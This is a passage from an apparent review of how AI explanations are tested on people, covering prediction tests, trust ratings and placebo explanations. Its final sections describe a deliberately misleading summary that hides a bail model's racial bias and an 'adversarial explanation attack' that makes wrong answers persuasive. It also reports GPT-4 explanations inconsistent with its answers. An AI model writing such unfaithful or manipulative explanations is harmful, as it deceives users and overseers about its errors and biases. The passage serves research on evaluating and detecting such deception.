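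Thirty-two undergraduates, who had all taken a course in computer science or statistics, gave 2,166 responses across 39 tests. Besides LIME, Anchors and prototypes, Hase and Bansal tested a "decision boundary" method, which shows a series of small edits to an input that ends when the model's output changes, and a composite of all four. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with 95 per cent margins of error. The first two columns of results combine both tests, and the last two combine both kinds of data.

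| Explanation | Film reviews | Incomes | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +0.99 ± 9.58 | +11.25 ± 8.83 | +5.70 ± 9.05 | +5.25 ± 10.59 |
| Anchors | +1.71 ± 9.43 | +5.01 ± 8.58 | +0.86 ± 10.48 | +5.66 ± 7.91 |
| Prototype | +3.68 ± 9.67 | +1.68 ± 10.07 | −2.64 ± 9.59 | +9.53 ± 8.55 |
| Decision boundary | −1.93 ± 13.25 | +5.27 ± 10.08 | −0.92 ± 11.87 | +2.48 ± 11.62 |
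| Composite | +3.80 ± 11.09 | +0.33 ± 10.30 | −2.07 ± 8.51 | +7.36 ± 9.38 |

Only two results were statistically significant. LIME improved predictions about incomes (p = .014), and prototypes improved predictions in the counterfactual test (p = .032). But the table has 20 comparisons, and if no explanation had any effect, about one would fall below .05 by chance. A common correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives .0025 here, and both p-values are well above that.

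The margins of error are large because there were about four tests for each combination of method and data, so the other 18 results do not show that the explanations were useless. The composite's effect in the counterfactual test, for instance, could plausibly range from a loss of 2 points to a gain of almost 17. Hase and Bansal advise caution for this reason.

Single items make some of the failures easy to understand. The model gave a positive output for a review that called a film "bittersweet" and "rich with human events". When these phrases were changed to "teary" and "vibrant with devoid events", the output became negative. Only seven of 13 participants predicted this after seeing explanations. The Anchors rule consisted of the word "bittersweet", so it didn't apply to the edited review. LIME gave tiny weights to all the words that changed. Both methods described what supported the original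 output but didn't identify what it depended on. No real reviewer would write the edited sentence, but Hase and Bansal wanted to cover everything a model might do, including with odd inputs.

### Rules, weights and the shape of the data

If LIME did help with incomes but not with film reviews, the kind of data may matter. Bin Rawshan and colleagues tested this with 340 people and about 27,600 predictions. Participants saw weights (the number each attribute is multiplied by), rules in the form of a decision tree, or both. One model rated wines and the other classified mushrooms.

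Weights helped most with the wines, where the attributes had a roughly linear relation to the output, and rules helped most with the mushrooms, where the relation was less linear. Differences between data sets could therefore partly explain why earlier comparisons of rules and weights reached different conclusions about which is better. People predicted less accurately when they had to recall the rules than when they could read them, but this was not true of weights. In Hase and Bansal's forward test, nobody could look back at the explanations, so a method that did badly there may have been hard to remember rather than hard to understand.

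The counterfactual task in this study was closer to what Doshi-Velez and Kim first proposed. Participants chose one attribute and changed it to get a different output. They did worse at this than at forward simulation because they had to reason backwards from the output they wanted.

### Heatmaps of wolves, leaves and foxes

Colin and colleagues tested explanations of image classifiers on 1,150 people recruited online. The explanations were heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that mattered most to the output. Each person saw only one kind of explanation, or none, which avoided the problem of a fixed order. Participants studied five images with the model's outputs, predicted its outputs for seven new images without heatmaps, and repeated this twice with further images. They could look back at the studied images throughout, so they had less to remember. A control group got heatmaps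 that marked eye-catching parts of the picture and had nothing to do with the model. If these had also helped, it might have been because people look harder at images with colours on them.

Colin and colleagues used three tasks. In the first, a model distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal. In the second, a model distinguished two families of leaves that laypeople can't tell apart by shape. The third used two kinds of fox that a well-known image classifier often confuses. They balanced right and wrong outputs for the dogs and foxes but not for the leaves, since they did not expect participants to know any botany.

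Each method's score was its users' accuracy divided by the accuracy of people without explanations, over all three rounds. A score of 1 means the heatmaps made no difference to accuracy.

| Heatmap method | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control (unrelated to the model) | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
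| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

Grad-CAM had the largest effect. By the last round of the husky task, its users correctly predicted 84 per cent of outputs, compared with 63 per cent for people without heatmaps. Occlusion and SmoothGrad also helped significantly there. Saliency did not, but it was one of the three methods that helped significantly with the leaves. None of the six methods helped with the foxes.

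Colin and colleagues think this is because a heatmap shows which part of an image affects the model's output, but not which feature of that part matters. If the heatmap highlights the snow behind a husky, the viewer immediately knows what matters. If it highlights a fox's ear, the viewer still doesn't know whether the model responds to the ear's shape, size or colour, and the two foxes have similar ears. They measured how alike the highlighted regions of the two classes looked in each task, and found that the heatmaps helped less when the regions were more alike. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from only three tasks, which also differed in their models and difficulty.

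They also compared usefulness with a standard faithfulness score, based on an erasure test that removes the highlighted pixels. Methods with better scores were not more useful, and in the husky and leaf tasks some of the least useful methods scored best. Faithfulness may still matter to users. The six methods produce heatmaps that look different, so a faithful one may have failed because it was hard to read.

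Baer and colleagues separated these factors. They moved the highlighted region so that it covered 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent of the feature that determined the class, without changing the heatmap's appearance. Each of their 200 participants saw one version. On average, participants predicted 69, 62.5, 54 and 52.5 per cent of the model's outputs correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Accuracy was clearly lower at 70 per cent coverage than at 100 (p < .001), but the study could not establish whether it was lower at 85. Large enough errors in an explanation therefore make users' predictions worse, but the smaller differences between real methods may have little effect.

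### Language models that explain themselves

Readers may generalise from a language model's explanation of its answer. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answer related questions as their explanations lead readers to expect. In one case, GPT-4 said that it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Morocco rarely eat pork, but then denied that pork belly was hard to find there.

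Chen and colleagues had a model answer a yes-or-no question and explain its answer. Language models then wrote ten related questions, and people decided whether the explanation implied an answer to each and, if so, which one. Precision is the share of implied answers that match the model's actual answers. If an explanation implies answers to six of the ten questions and the model gives five of those answers, its precision is 5/6, or 83 per cent. A second measure, generality, is one minus the average similarity between the questions for which the explanation implies an answer, so an explanation scores higher if it applies to more varied questions.

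Precision was about 77 per cent for GPT-3.5 and between 81 and 84 per cent for GPT-4. It made little difference whether the model wrote its reasoning before the answer or justified the answer afterwards, even though reasoning written first is part of the input from which the model produces its answer. Precision also had almost no correlation with how plausible people found the explanation (0.012), so choosing the explanations that people like would not have selected the ones that predict the model.

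Chen and colleagues' study lacks two of Hase and Bansal's controls. People could decline to answer, which they did for more than 40 per cent of the questions, and nobody made predictions without seeing an explanation. Most people know that penguins can't fly and would expect GPT-4 to know it too, so some of the 80 per cent must come from general knowledge. The study did show that people used the explanations. When the researchers made a model argue for the answer it had not chosen, precision fell from 83 to 38 per cent. This shows that an explanation can mislead people about a model, but not that a normal one helps them predict it better than they could from general knowledge.

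*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) added the missing baseline, which is how well people predict without an explanation. Twenty-eight volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first without its explanation of the original answer and then with it. They had to guess every time. Accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent. Each round had 700 predictions, so the gain was 14 correct answers, which could be chance. The volunteers' average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

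Accuracy depended heavily on who or what wrote the follow-up questions. When language models wrote them, as in the earlier study, Hong and Roth's participants were right only 47 to 58 per cent of the time, even with explanations. Chen and colleagues' participants were right 80 per cent of the time, probably in part because they could decline to answer. If they had guessed at random instead of declining, they would have been right about two-thirds of the time. But Hong and Roth's participants were right at least 80 per cent of the time when the follow-up added a relevant fact to the original question, replaced a key word with a related one, or swapped "all" for "some". Many of these questions were so close to the original that people could predict the same answer again, which left little for an explanation to add.

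The volunteers also wrote down their reasons. Explanations helped when they contained a criterion that applied to the new question. In other cases, a convincing detail led people to abandon a correct guess. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant wrongly inferred that the model would call police work dangerous.

### Prediction and understanding

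These studies all treat prediction as a sign of understanding. Hase and Bansal write that simulatability indicates that a person understands why a model produces its outputs. Colin and colleagues go further and say that we understand a model's rules if we can use them to predict what it will do. But there are reasons to think that people can predict a model's behavior without understanding it, and the reverse.

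People can predict a model without understanding it. Ana did so by judging films, and some of Hong and Roth's volunteers by repeating the previous answer. Better controls remove shortcuts like these, but only the ones that the test's designers think of.

People can also understand something important about a model and still predict it badly. Someone who learns that a classifier recognises wolves by the snow in the background knows enough not to use it, even if she can't predict how it will label a husky on patchy snow. Someone else may know every step of a model's calculation but be unable to predict the result because the calculation is too long to do in her head. As Chen and colleagues point out, a complete list of a network's internal numbers is a perfectly faithful explanation, but no reader could use it to predict what the network will do.

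Baer and colleagues provide some evidence on how closely predicting an AI's outputs is tied to understanding how it works. After the prediction test, they asked people what pattern the AI used. Of the 51 people given fully correct explanations, 23 had predicted at least 16 of the 20 outputs. Twelve of these 23 described the right pattern, nine described a wrong one, and two described none. Luck can't account for their scores, since someone guessing would reach 16 only about once in 170 attempts. The 11 who didn't describe the right pattern may still have had some idea how the system worked. Only the peak or valley separated the two classes, so they must have been responding to it in some way, and may have lacked the words for an abstract squiggle. In the group with 85 per cent coverage, nine of the 17 people who described the right pattern scored below 16. Some of them may have mentioned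 "peaks" without knowing how to use them to predict the output.

Researchers who defend the test usually reply by claiming less for it. Baer and colleagues regard prediction as one of several abilities that make up understanding. They call it a minimal requirement because an explanation that doesn't help people predict a model under controlled conditions is unlikely to improve their decisions in practice. *CoAX* (2026) similarly defends forward simulation as a prerequisite for working well with an AI system. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, accept that an explanation can improve predictions and still be unfaithful or lead to misplaced trust.

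Requiring that an explanation at least help people predict the model is better than equating prediction with understanding, but an explanation can be useful for some purposes without meeting even that requirement. The outlier warning in the apartment experiments helped people resist the model's worst predictions, but it didn't explain how the model calculated prices, so it would have appeared useless in a simulation test. If an explanation is meant to help people catch mistakes, researchers need to measure how many mistakes people catch.

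## Ratings of explanations and stand-in tasks

Many studies ask people how good an explanation is, how satisfied they are with it or how much they trust the system, and treat higher ratings as a sign of a better explanation. Unlike prediction tests, these ratings have no right answers. Other studies use a task that has right answers, but it is simpler than the decision the system is meant to support.

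### Descriptive and persuasive explanations

Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, argued that testing explanations on people can favour those that suit their readers over those that best match the model. A descriptive explanation matches the model as closely as possible in a given form, such as a decision tree with fewer than ten levels. A persuasive explanation gives up some of this accuracy to suit its readers, for instance by fitting what they already believe.

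Suppose a lending model relies mainly on applicants' postcodes, but loan officers assume it relies on income. They will probably rate an explanation that lists income first as more sensible than one that lists postcode first. Researchers who use these ratings to choose between the two will pick the explanation that hides the model's reliance on postcodes. Herman expected publication to make this worse, because researchers copy the methods with the best published scores without knowing how much of a score came from matching users' assumptions.

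Herman proposed two remedies. One is to build the most accurate explanation first, check it against the model without involving people, and only then simplify it, for example by cutting a 40-level tree down to ten levels. The other is to add users' beliefs to the formula that the explanation method minimises:

C × Σ (output the user expects − output the explanation predicts)²

The sum covers a set of inputs. C lies between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly users trust their own judgement over the explanation. At C = 0 users' beliefs have no effect, and a larger C moves the explanation closer to those beliefs. Researchers could then see how much they were adjusting the explanation to fit users' beliefs. Herman acknowledged, however, that finding out what users believe is expensive and that any belief left out would still cause hidden bias.

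Herman's paper presents an argument but no experiment, and its broad idea of persuasion includes honest shortening. An explanation that leaves out minor factors may still help people predict the model's output, but one that names the wrong main factor should not. The argument is therefore a bigger problem for ratings than for prediction tests. If a test included a rich applicant with an unfavourable postcode, loan officers who believed the explanation about income would predict the wrong output.

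### Ratings and correct predictions

Hase and Bansal collected ratings during their prediction tests, so they could check whether people did better with the explanations they rated highly. Participants answered the question "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" on a seven-point scale. On the income data, the composite explanation averaged 5.10, second only to LIME, but barely changed people's accuracy. Prototypes had the lowest average on that data, 4.20, but were the only method that significantly improved accuracy in the counterfactual test when both kinds of data were combined.

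Hase and Bansal compared ratings with individual answers in the counterfactual test. For film reviews, moving from a rating of 4 to 5 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in the chance of a correct prediction. For incomes, the range was −2.6 to +5.3. Both ranges include zero, so there is no good evidence that ratings predicted success. But both also include effects large enough to be useful, since five points per step would add up to roughly 15 points between a rating of 4 and a rating of 7. Hase and Bansal note that they have not ruled out a link. They also measured whether the final prediction was right, which is not quite the same as whether the explanation had helped.

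People can also be convinced by an explanation of a wrong output. In *HIVE* (2021), a framework for testing explanations of image classifiers, participants found 60 per cent of the explanations for incorrect predictions convincing. People can overrate their own understanding too. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) describes work by Chromik and colleagues in which people thought they understood a system from a few inadequate explanations, then lowered their ratings after a test of what they knew.

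### Two tasks with the same plates of food

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, compared a prediction task with the decision it was supposed to stand in for. Both of their online experiments used 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on the plate. The AI was right 75 per cent of the time. It gave two kinds of explanation, and each participant saw 12 meals with each kind:

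- An inductive explanation showed four other plates that the AI considered similar, leaving people to draw their own conclusion.
- A deductive explanation listed the main ingredients that the AI had recognised.

In the stand-in task, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. In the actual task, people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendations with explanations, 19 saw recommendations alone, and 18 had no AI.

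| Measure | Example plates | Ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-in task: trust (1–5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Stand-in task: preferred this AI | 62% | 38% |
| Stand-in task: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Actual task: trust (1–5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Actual task: preferred this AI | 37% | 63% |
| Actual task: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Actual task: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

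People who predicted the AI's decisions trusted and preferred the example plates, while people who made the decisions themselves trusted and preferred the ingredient lists. But the second group caught fewer errors with the ingredient lists, accepting 52 per cent of the AI's wrong recommendations, compared with 37 per cent with example plates (p = .01). Discrimination was 29 points with ingredient lists and 41 with example plates. A designer who relied on ratings from the actual task would have chosen the worse explanation for catching errors. Accuracy in the stand-in task was the same for both explanations, so it would not have helped the designer choose. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

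Ratings were a better guide to the simpler question of whether to explain at all. In the actual task, people given explanations rated their trust in the AI higher than people given only recommendations (3.56 against 3.17), and they were also right more often (74 per cent against 68).

Buçinca and colleagues think the preferences reversed because of mental effort. People found the ingredient lists more demanding in the stand-in task, where they had to study the explanations, so they preferred the example plates. In the actual task they could avoid the effort by accepting the recommendation, and may have thought an AI with demanding explanations was more competent. The researchers also asked 11 people to do the actual task while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the example plates, as in the stand-in task, perhaps because talking made them pay attention to the explanations. But most of the 11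 were graduate students, and the online participants were Mechanical Turk workers, so the difference in preferences may be due to who took part instead.

The stand-in task was also a weak prediction test. Participants knew the true fat content, so anyone who assumed that the AI was always right would have scored 75 per cent, above the actual average of 64. Showing equal numbers of right and wrong AI decisions, as Hase and Bansal did, would have removed this shortcut. The results show that a stand-in task can mislead designers, but a better one might have detected the difference between the two explanations.

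### Explanations with nothing in them

When people who see an explanation give higher ratings than people who don't, they may be responding to its content or just to being given a reason. Researchers can separate the two effects by showing another group what is often called a placebic explanation, which looks normal but contains no useful information.

The idea comes from an experiment by Langer and colleagues at a library photocopier. A researcher asked people to let her go first. For a small job, 60 per cent agreed when she gave no reason and 94 per cent when she said she was in a rush. When she said she had to make copies, which is true of everyone at a photocopier, 93 per cent agreed.

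Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, used a mock-up of a diet app to test whether empty explanations affect trust. Thirty people, ten per group, planned meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad. One group got no explanations, another got empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm", and the third got real ones about calories and nutrients. On four of the five trust questions, the groups with empty and real explanations had the same median score, 4 out of 5. The group without explanations had a median of 3 on most of them. Four people in each group with explanations chose the salad that the app recommended for lunch, but nobody in the group without explanations did.

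With ten people per group, the difference in salad choices could be chance (an exact test comparing 0 of 10 with 4 of 10 gives p = 0.09). One of the empty explanations also included a promise that the recommendation would give users the best result. Some users mentioned this promise when they explained their choice of lunch, so the text wasn't entirely empty.

Later studies also tested what people had learned. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), people practised chess puzzles with an AI assistant and then solved new ones alone. Some were given empty explanations, such as that a move was the most advantageous, and others were given informative ones, such as that it attacked the king and rook at once. Those given informative explanations scored higher on the new puzzles (p = 0.024), but satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups. *Beyond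 Satisfaction* describes a similar experiment in which 189 people learned when to start claiming an American state pension. Informative explanations led to smaller errors than empty ones (p = 0.0025), although people found both equally satisfying.

These experiments also show why researchers need a group that gets no explanations as well as one that gets empty ones. Comparing informative explanations with empty ones tests whether the content made a difference, but not whether giving an explanation was better than giving none. Informative explanations did not clearly reduce errors or raise scores compared with no explanation in either study, but people who received them in the pension study earned larger bonuses for accurate answers (p = .036).

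An explanation doesn't always raise ratings. Shymanski and colleagues expected the chess players to be more satisfied with empty explanations than with none, but found no significant difference. They suspect the explanations annoyed players because the rest of the screen blurred whenever one appeared. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. A good control explanation therefore has to look as sensible as the real one, or people may rate it lower for looking odd.

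Swapping explanations between cases keeps their style and vocabulary but removes their connection with the case. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), the task was to judge the size of a model's error from its inputs, some statistics and, in two of the three conditions, a text written by a language model. Accuracy was 45.0 per cent without a text, 47.9 per cent with the text for that case and 45.8 per cent with a text from another case. Confidence was slightly higher with either text than without one, although the increase for swapped texts just missed significance (p = .051). Swapping removes only what is specific to a case, so a swapped text may still contain useful information about the model in general.

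In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) had 796 people compare pairs of models that priced Airbnb listings. For each pair, participants saw bar charts of the features that supposedly mattered most and chose the model they thought would be more accurate in the real world. One group saw bars of random length. The other groups saw the weights from two kinds of linear regression, ridge and lasso, or from SHAP, a method that divides a complicated model's output among its features. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

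| Source of the bars | 19 features | 19 features plus 8 more |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5 | 60.2 |
| Ridge | 55.1 | 46.7 |
| Lasso | 54.1 | 54.3 |
| SHAP | 52.6 | 69.5 |

Random bars contain no information about the models, so people should have been right half the time. With the extra features, they were right 60.2 per cent of the time. Dinu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that people chose the model with the smaller error displayed on the screen, despite instructions not to rely on it. Doing so would have given the right answer for five of the ten examples in the first version and six of the ten in the second, which almost exactly matches the random group's scores.

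The control is still a better baseline than 50 per cent. With the extra features, SHAP beat guessing by 19.5 points but random bars by only 9.3, and ridge did 13.5 points worse than random bars. Perhaps ridge's weights distracted people from the displayed errors. But everyone saw bars of some kind, so the experiment can't show whether people would have chosen better with no explanation.

### Whether higher trust was deserved

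Several recent studies report that explanations increased people's trust in a system. This is an improvement only if the system was trustworthy or people learned when to trust it.

Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do*, asked 213 people to adjust a simulated egg cooker, starting from an AI's recommended settings. People first cooked three eggs without explanations, then three with explanations of which settings to adjust. The share of perfect eggs rose from 29 to 54 per cent, and the average total on a standard questionnaire, Trust in Automation, rose from 58.6 to 61.2. Since the eggs with explanations always came second, practice could account for some of both increases. Scores also rose on the questions about people's general readiness to trust automated systems, which advice about eggs should hardly affect. The explanations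 did help with the task, so some extra trust was reasonable, but the study did not test whether people would trust bad explanations less.

In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems*, Sunny (2025) had participants use two AI systems that advised on loans, a good one that was about 90 per cent accurate and a bad one that was about 65 per cent accurate. Average trust was 2.98 out of 5 without explanations and 4.22 with interactive ones. These averages combine both systems, so they do not show whether explanations increased trust in the good system, the bad one or both. The study had only 15 participants, divided between four kinds of display. Agreeing with one item on the trust scale, "I can count on it to be correct all the time", raised the trust score even though the statement was false for both systems.

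Experts can also trust a system too much. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes a trial in which people experienced in the task marked brief awakenings in sleep recordings. On average, they rated their trust at 7.3 for an AI without explanations and 8.8 for one with them, slightly higher than the 8.4 they gave their own unaided work. Because the researchers also measured performance, they could identify one participant who was enthusiastic about the AI but performed poorly with it, which they describe as misplaced trust.

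Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, tested whether explanations led people to trust the better of two answers. For each of 30 questions, crowd workers compared an answer based on relevant sources with one that had no sources or covered only part of the topic. They said which they trusted more, then judged the same pair again with explanations. They trusted the better answer more in 84 of 300 comparisons without explanations and in 165 with them.

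This is better evidence than a higher average rating, but it has limits. The explanations stated the weaker answer's faults, such as its lack of a traceable origin, so people may simply have believed the label. Attaching that label to the better answer in some comparisons would have shown whether they also checked the answers. Only 21 workers took part, and six of them supplied 180 of the 300 comparisons. People also had their own reasons to prefer the weaker answer, such as its clear and practical advice.

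To find out whether trust is deserved, a study has to report people's responses to right and wrong outputs separately, as Palod and colleagues did alongside their trust ratings. A behavioural measure has the same problem as a trust rating if it only tracks how closely people follow the system. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) reports that, of three kinds of explanation, only one improved both people's understanding of a model and their "demonstrated trust" in it, but more demonstrated trust is an improvement only if the model's predictions are good.

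### What ratings can measure

Some goals are attitudes, and the obvious way to measure them is to ask people. A hospital gets no benefit from an accurate system that its doctors refuse to use, so it has good reason to ask them whether they would use it. Buçinca and colleagues accept that trust and preference may predict whether people intend to pay attention to an AI and follow its recommendations. Mental effort is also partly subjective. In the egg study, people reported that the task was less mentally demanding with explanations, even though they had more to read.

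A validated questionnaire measures attitudes such as satisfaction better than a single improvised question. Researchers can ask experts whether each item belongs in the questionnaire, and check that items meant to measure the same attitude get similar answers. These checks help establish that a satisfaction scale measures satisfaction. They don't show that satisfied people understand the system. To test that, researchers need to compare people's satisfaction ratings with their performance.

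Fairness is harder to measure because both people's attitudes and the facts matter. A bank may reasonably want refused applicants to feel fairly treated, and only the applicants can say whether they do. But Sunny noticed that participants often equated understandable decisions with fair ones, and were more willing to accept the less accurate system's decisions when they could follow or challenge its reasoning. An applicant may therefore feel fairly treated after a clear explanation of a wrong decision, so someone has to examine the decision itself to find out whether the bank treated her fairly.

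## Experiments with persuasive and misleading explanations

To show that an explanation led people to trust a model more than it deserved, researchers need to know that the model was faulty, or at least that the answer people saw was wrong. They can ensure this by building a faulty model or choosing wrong answers in advance.

### An accurate summary of a biased model

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) built a model that classified criminal defendants as risky or not risky, to inform bail decisions. The model used race and gender, which experts in law and criminal justice would want it to ignore. It had separate rules for African American defendants, and one of them classified men who paid no rent as risky. The model consisted of readable if-then rules, so the researchers could show experts exactly how it worked and ask whether they trusted it.

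The researchers also produced a misleading summary of the model by adapting a method that searches for a short list of rules with nearly the same outputs as the model. The summary left out race and gender and favoured features that experts expected to see, such as earlier time in jail or failures to appear in court. Experts were 9.8 times more likely to trust the model after seeing this summary than after seeing the real rules. If 9.8 is a ratio of percentages, at most about 10 per cent of experts trusted the model after seeing the real rules.

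Methods for summarising models usually aim for high fidelity, meaning the summary gives the same output as the model in as many cases as possible. Lakkaraju and Bastani proved that even a summary with perfect fidelity can fail to reveal the model's biases, contrary to what the designers of these methods assume. Suppose a model refuses bail to everyone from one ethnic group and nobody else, and everyone in that group rents a home while everyone else owns one. A summary with the single rule "refuse bail to people who rent" would match every output without mentioning ethnicity.

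Real features rarely line up so neatly, so the researchers also worked out how much mismatch is possible. A misleading summary exists if

L(E, B) + 2ε_R + ε_A ≤ ε₊

Here L(E, B) is the share of cases in which the best summary that can use any feature disagrees with the model. ε_R is the share in which the model disagrees with the best substitute model that uses only acceptable features. ε_A is the extra error from summarising that substitute with acceptable features alone, and ε₊ is the largest error that users tolerate. If the first three are 2, 3 and 1 per cent, the left side is 2 + 6 + 1 = 9 per cent, so users who tolerate 10 per cent could be misled. The result assumes that people trust any summary that is accurate enough, includes the features they want and omits the ones they object to.

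High fidelity therefore doesn't make an explanation faithful. A forward simulation test could miss the problem too, because someone who learned the misleading rules would predict most of the model's outputs correctly. A counterfactual test could expose it, but only if some of the edits changed only a defendant's race.

The experts could not have detected the model's bias from the summary, so their trust in the model isn't a sign of carelessness. The experiment is evidence that whoever writes a summary can hide a fault from knowledgeable readers. It is weaker evidence of how people respond when the signs of a mistake are visible.

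### Agreement with right and wrong recommendations

Explanations can raise trust in wrong outputs even when nobody designs them to mislead. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that studies reporting a benefit from explanations mostly used an AI that was much more accurate than the people it advised. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1 per cent of the time, the AI 87.0 per cent, and people with the AI's help 74.6 per cent. In the apartment and fat-content experiments, too, participants would have done better on average by copying the AI.

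In such a study, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will raise their accuracy. Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 90 right, and people accept 70 per cent of its answers whether they are right or wrong. People will correctly accept 63 right answers and correctly reject three wrong ones, for a total of 66. An explanation that raises acceptance to 90 per cent for right and wrong answers alike increases the total to 82, although discrimination is zero both before and after. If the AI had got only 50 questions right, the same explanation would have left the total at 50.

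Bansal and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing questions on which the AI was about as accurate as their participants. They tested 1,626 people on three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, judging the same for book reviews, and answering logical-reasoning questions from a law-school admission test. The comparison group saw the AI's answer and confidence but no explanation.

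People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not significantly improve their performance further. Explanations often made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

A pilot study with 150 people suggests one way explanations can increase agreement with an AI's wrong verdicts. Some participants saw highlights on the words that most supported the AI's verdict on a beer review. If a review opened with praise and ended with a complaint, a reader could stop at the highlighted opening and miss the end. Other participants also saw the words that supported the opposite verdict, in a different colour. Explanations increased agreement with wrong verdicts less in this group, presumably because the second colour drew attention to the alternative. But participants who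 saw only the supporting words highlighted were more accurate overall.

The researchers then tried explaining only the AI's verdict when it was confident and both possible verdicts when it wasn't. This did not significantly improve accuracy either, although participants' agreement with the AI seemed to shift in the right direction. Participants in the pilot had complained that some highlights were unrelated to the AI's verdicts, so better explanations might have helped more.

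In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues found that people overestimated the accuracy of language models' answers when they read the models' default explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. A study that compares short and long explanations therefore needs to separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of its length.

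Some features of an explanation seem to help people find mistakes. Palod and colleagues cite work by Kim and colleagues (2025) on general-knowledge questions, in which language models' explanations increased people's reliance on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the models cited sources or when an explanation contained inconsistencies.

### Changing how an explanation is framed

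In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) studied explanations written to make wrong answers convincing. They imagined an attacker who can't change an AI system's answers but can change the text that justifies them, for instance by tampering with the software between the model and its users. They call this an adversarial explanation attack.

Each of 205 participants, recruited from a US university and Mechanical Turk, answered questions about 40 multiple-choice exam problems. The screen displayed the problem, the AI's answer and an explanation of two to five sentences. The answer was right in ten cases and wrong in 30. A language model wrote all the explanations, which varied in four ways:

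- Reasoning: the explanation could use an analogy, go through the problem step by step, point to the features that mattered, describe what would have changed the answer, admit some uncertainty or present the question in a different light. A plain statement served as the baseline.
- Evidence: it could cite sources and statistics, give an equation or proof (in mathematics and logic only), or refer vaguely to patterns the model had learned.
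- Tone: it could be neutral, flattering or sympathetic.
- Format: it could be plain text or use devices such as bullet points, tables and emoji.

One sample problem asked what keeps food out of the larynx during swallowing. The AI answered "upward movement of the epiglottis", and the explanation compared the epiglottis to a smart lid over the airway and cited a medical textbook with its ISBN. The epiglottis actually folds downwards, which a careful reader might have inferred from the comparison with a lid.

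Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and chose a reason for the rating. They could say that they were confident about the answer regardless of the explanation, that the explanation was or wasn't convincing, that they did or didn't trust AI models, or something else. The results for the three main reasons were:

| Reason for the rating | Share of ratings (wrong answers) | Average trust (wrong answers) | Share of ratings (right answers) | Average trust (right answers) |
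|---|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 65.0% | 4.53 | 64.5% | 4.59 |
| Their own knowledge | 19.9% | 4.47 | 24.6% | 5.76 |
| Their view of AI | 14.4% | 4.03 | 10.6% | 3.98 |

When people based their rating on the explanation, they trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones. The difference of 0.06 points was not significant (p = .253), and its 95 per cent interval ran from −0.05 to 0.18, so a large difference in this group is unlikely. When people used their own knowledge, they trusted right answers 1.29 points more than wrong ones.

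### What the near-equal ratings leave out

The figures of 4.53 and 4.59 describe about two-thirds of the ratings. Going by the paper's averages for each field, average trust across all ratings was 4.43 for wrong answers and 4.81 for right ones. A regression gives almost the same difference, 0.37 points (p < .001). People could therefore tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent, but the difference is small on a seven-point scale, and their average trust in wrong answers was still above the midpoint.

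The smaller group of ratings is also a biased selection, because people chose a reason after seeing the answer and the explanation. Someone who knows that an answer about the French Revolution is wrong will probably rate it low and say that she relied on her own knowledge, which removes her rating from the comparison. The ratings based on the explanation come disproportionately from people who didn't know the answer, so it isn't surprising that they had trouble spotting the wrong ones. Fan and colleagues point out that people cited the explanation about equally often for right and wrong answers, but the two sets of ratings could still come from different people answering different questions.

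A more basic problem is that everyone saw an explanation. People might have rated right and wrong answers about equally because the explanations persuaded them, or because the questions were too hard for them to judge with or without an explanation. Telling these apart would require another group that saw only the answers. The study shows that explanations of wrong answers could look about as good as explanations of right ones, but it doesn't measure how much trust the explanations added.

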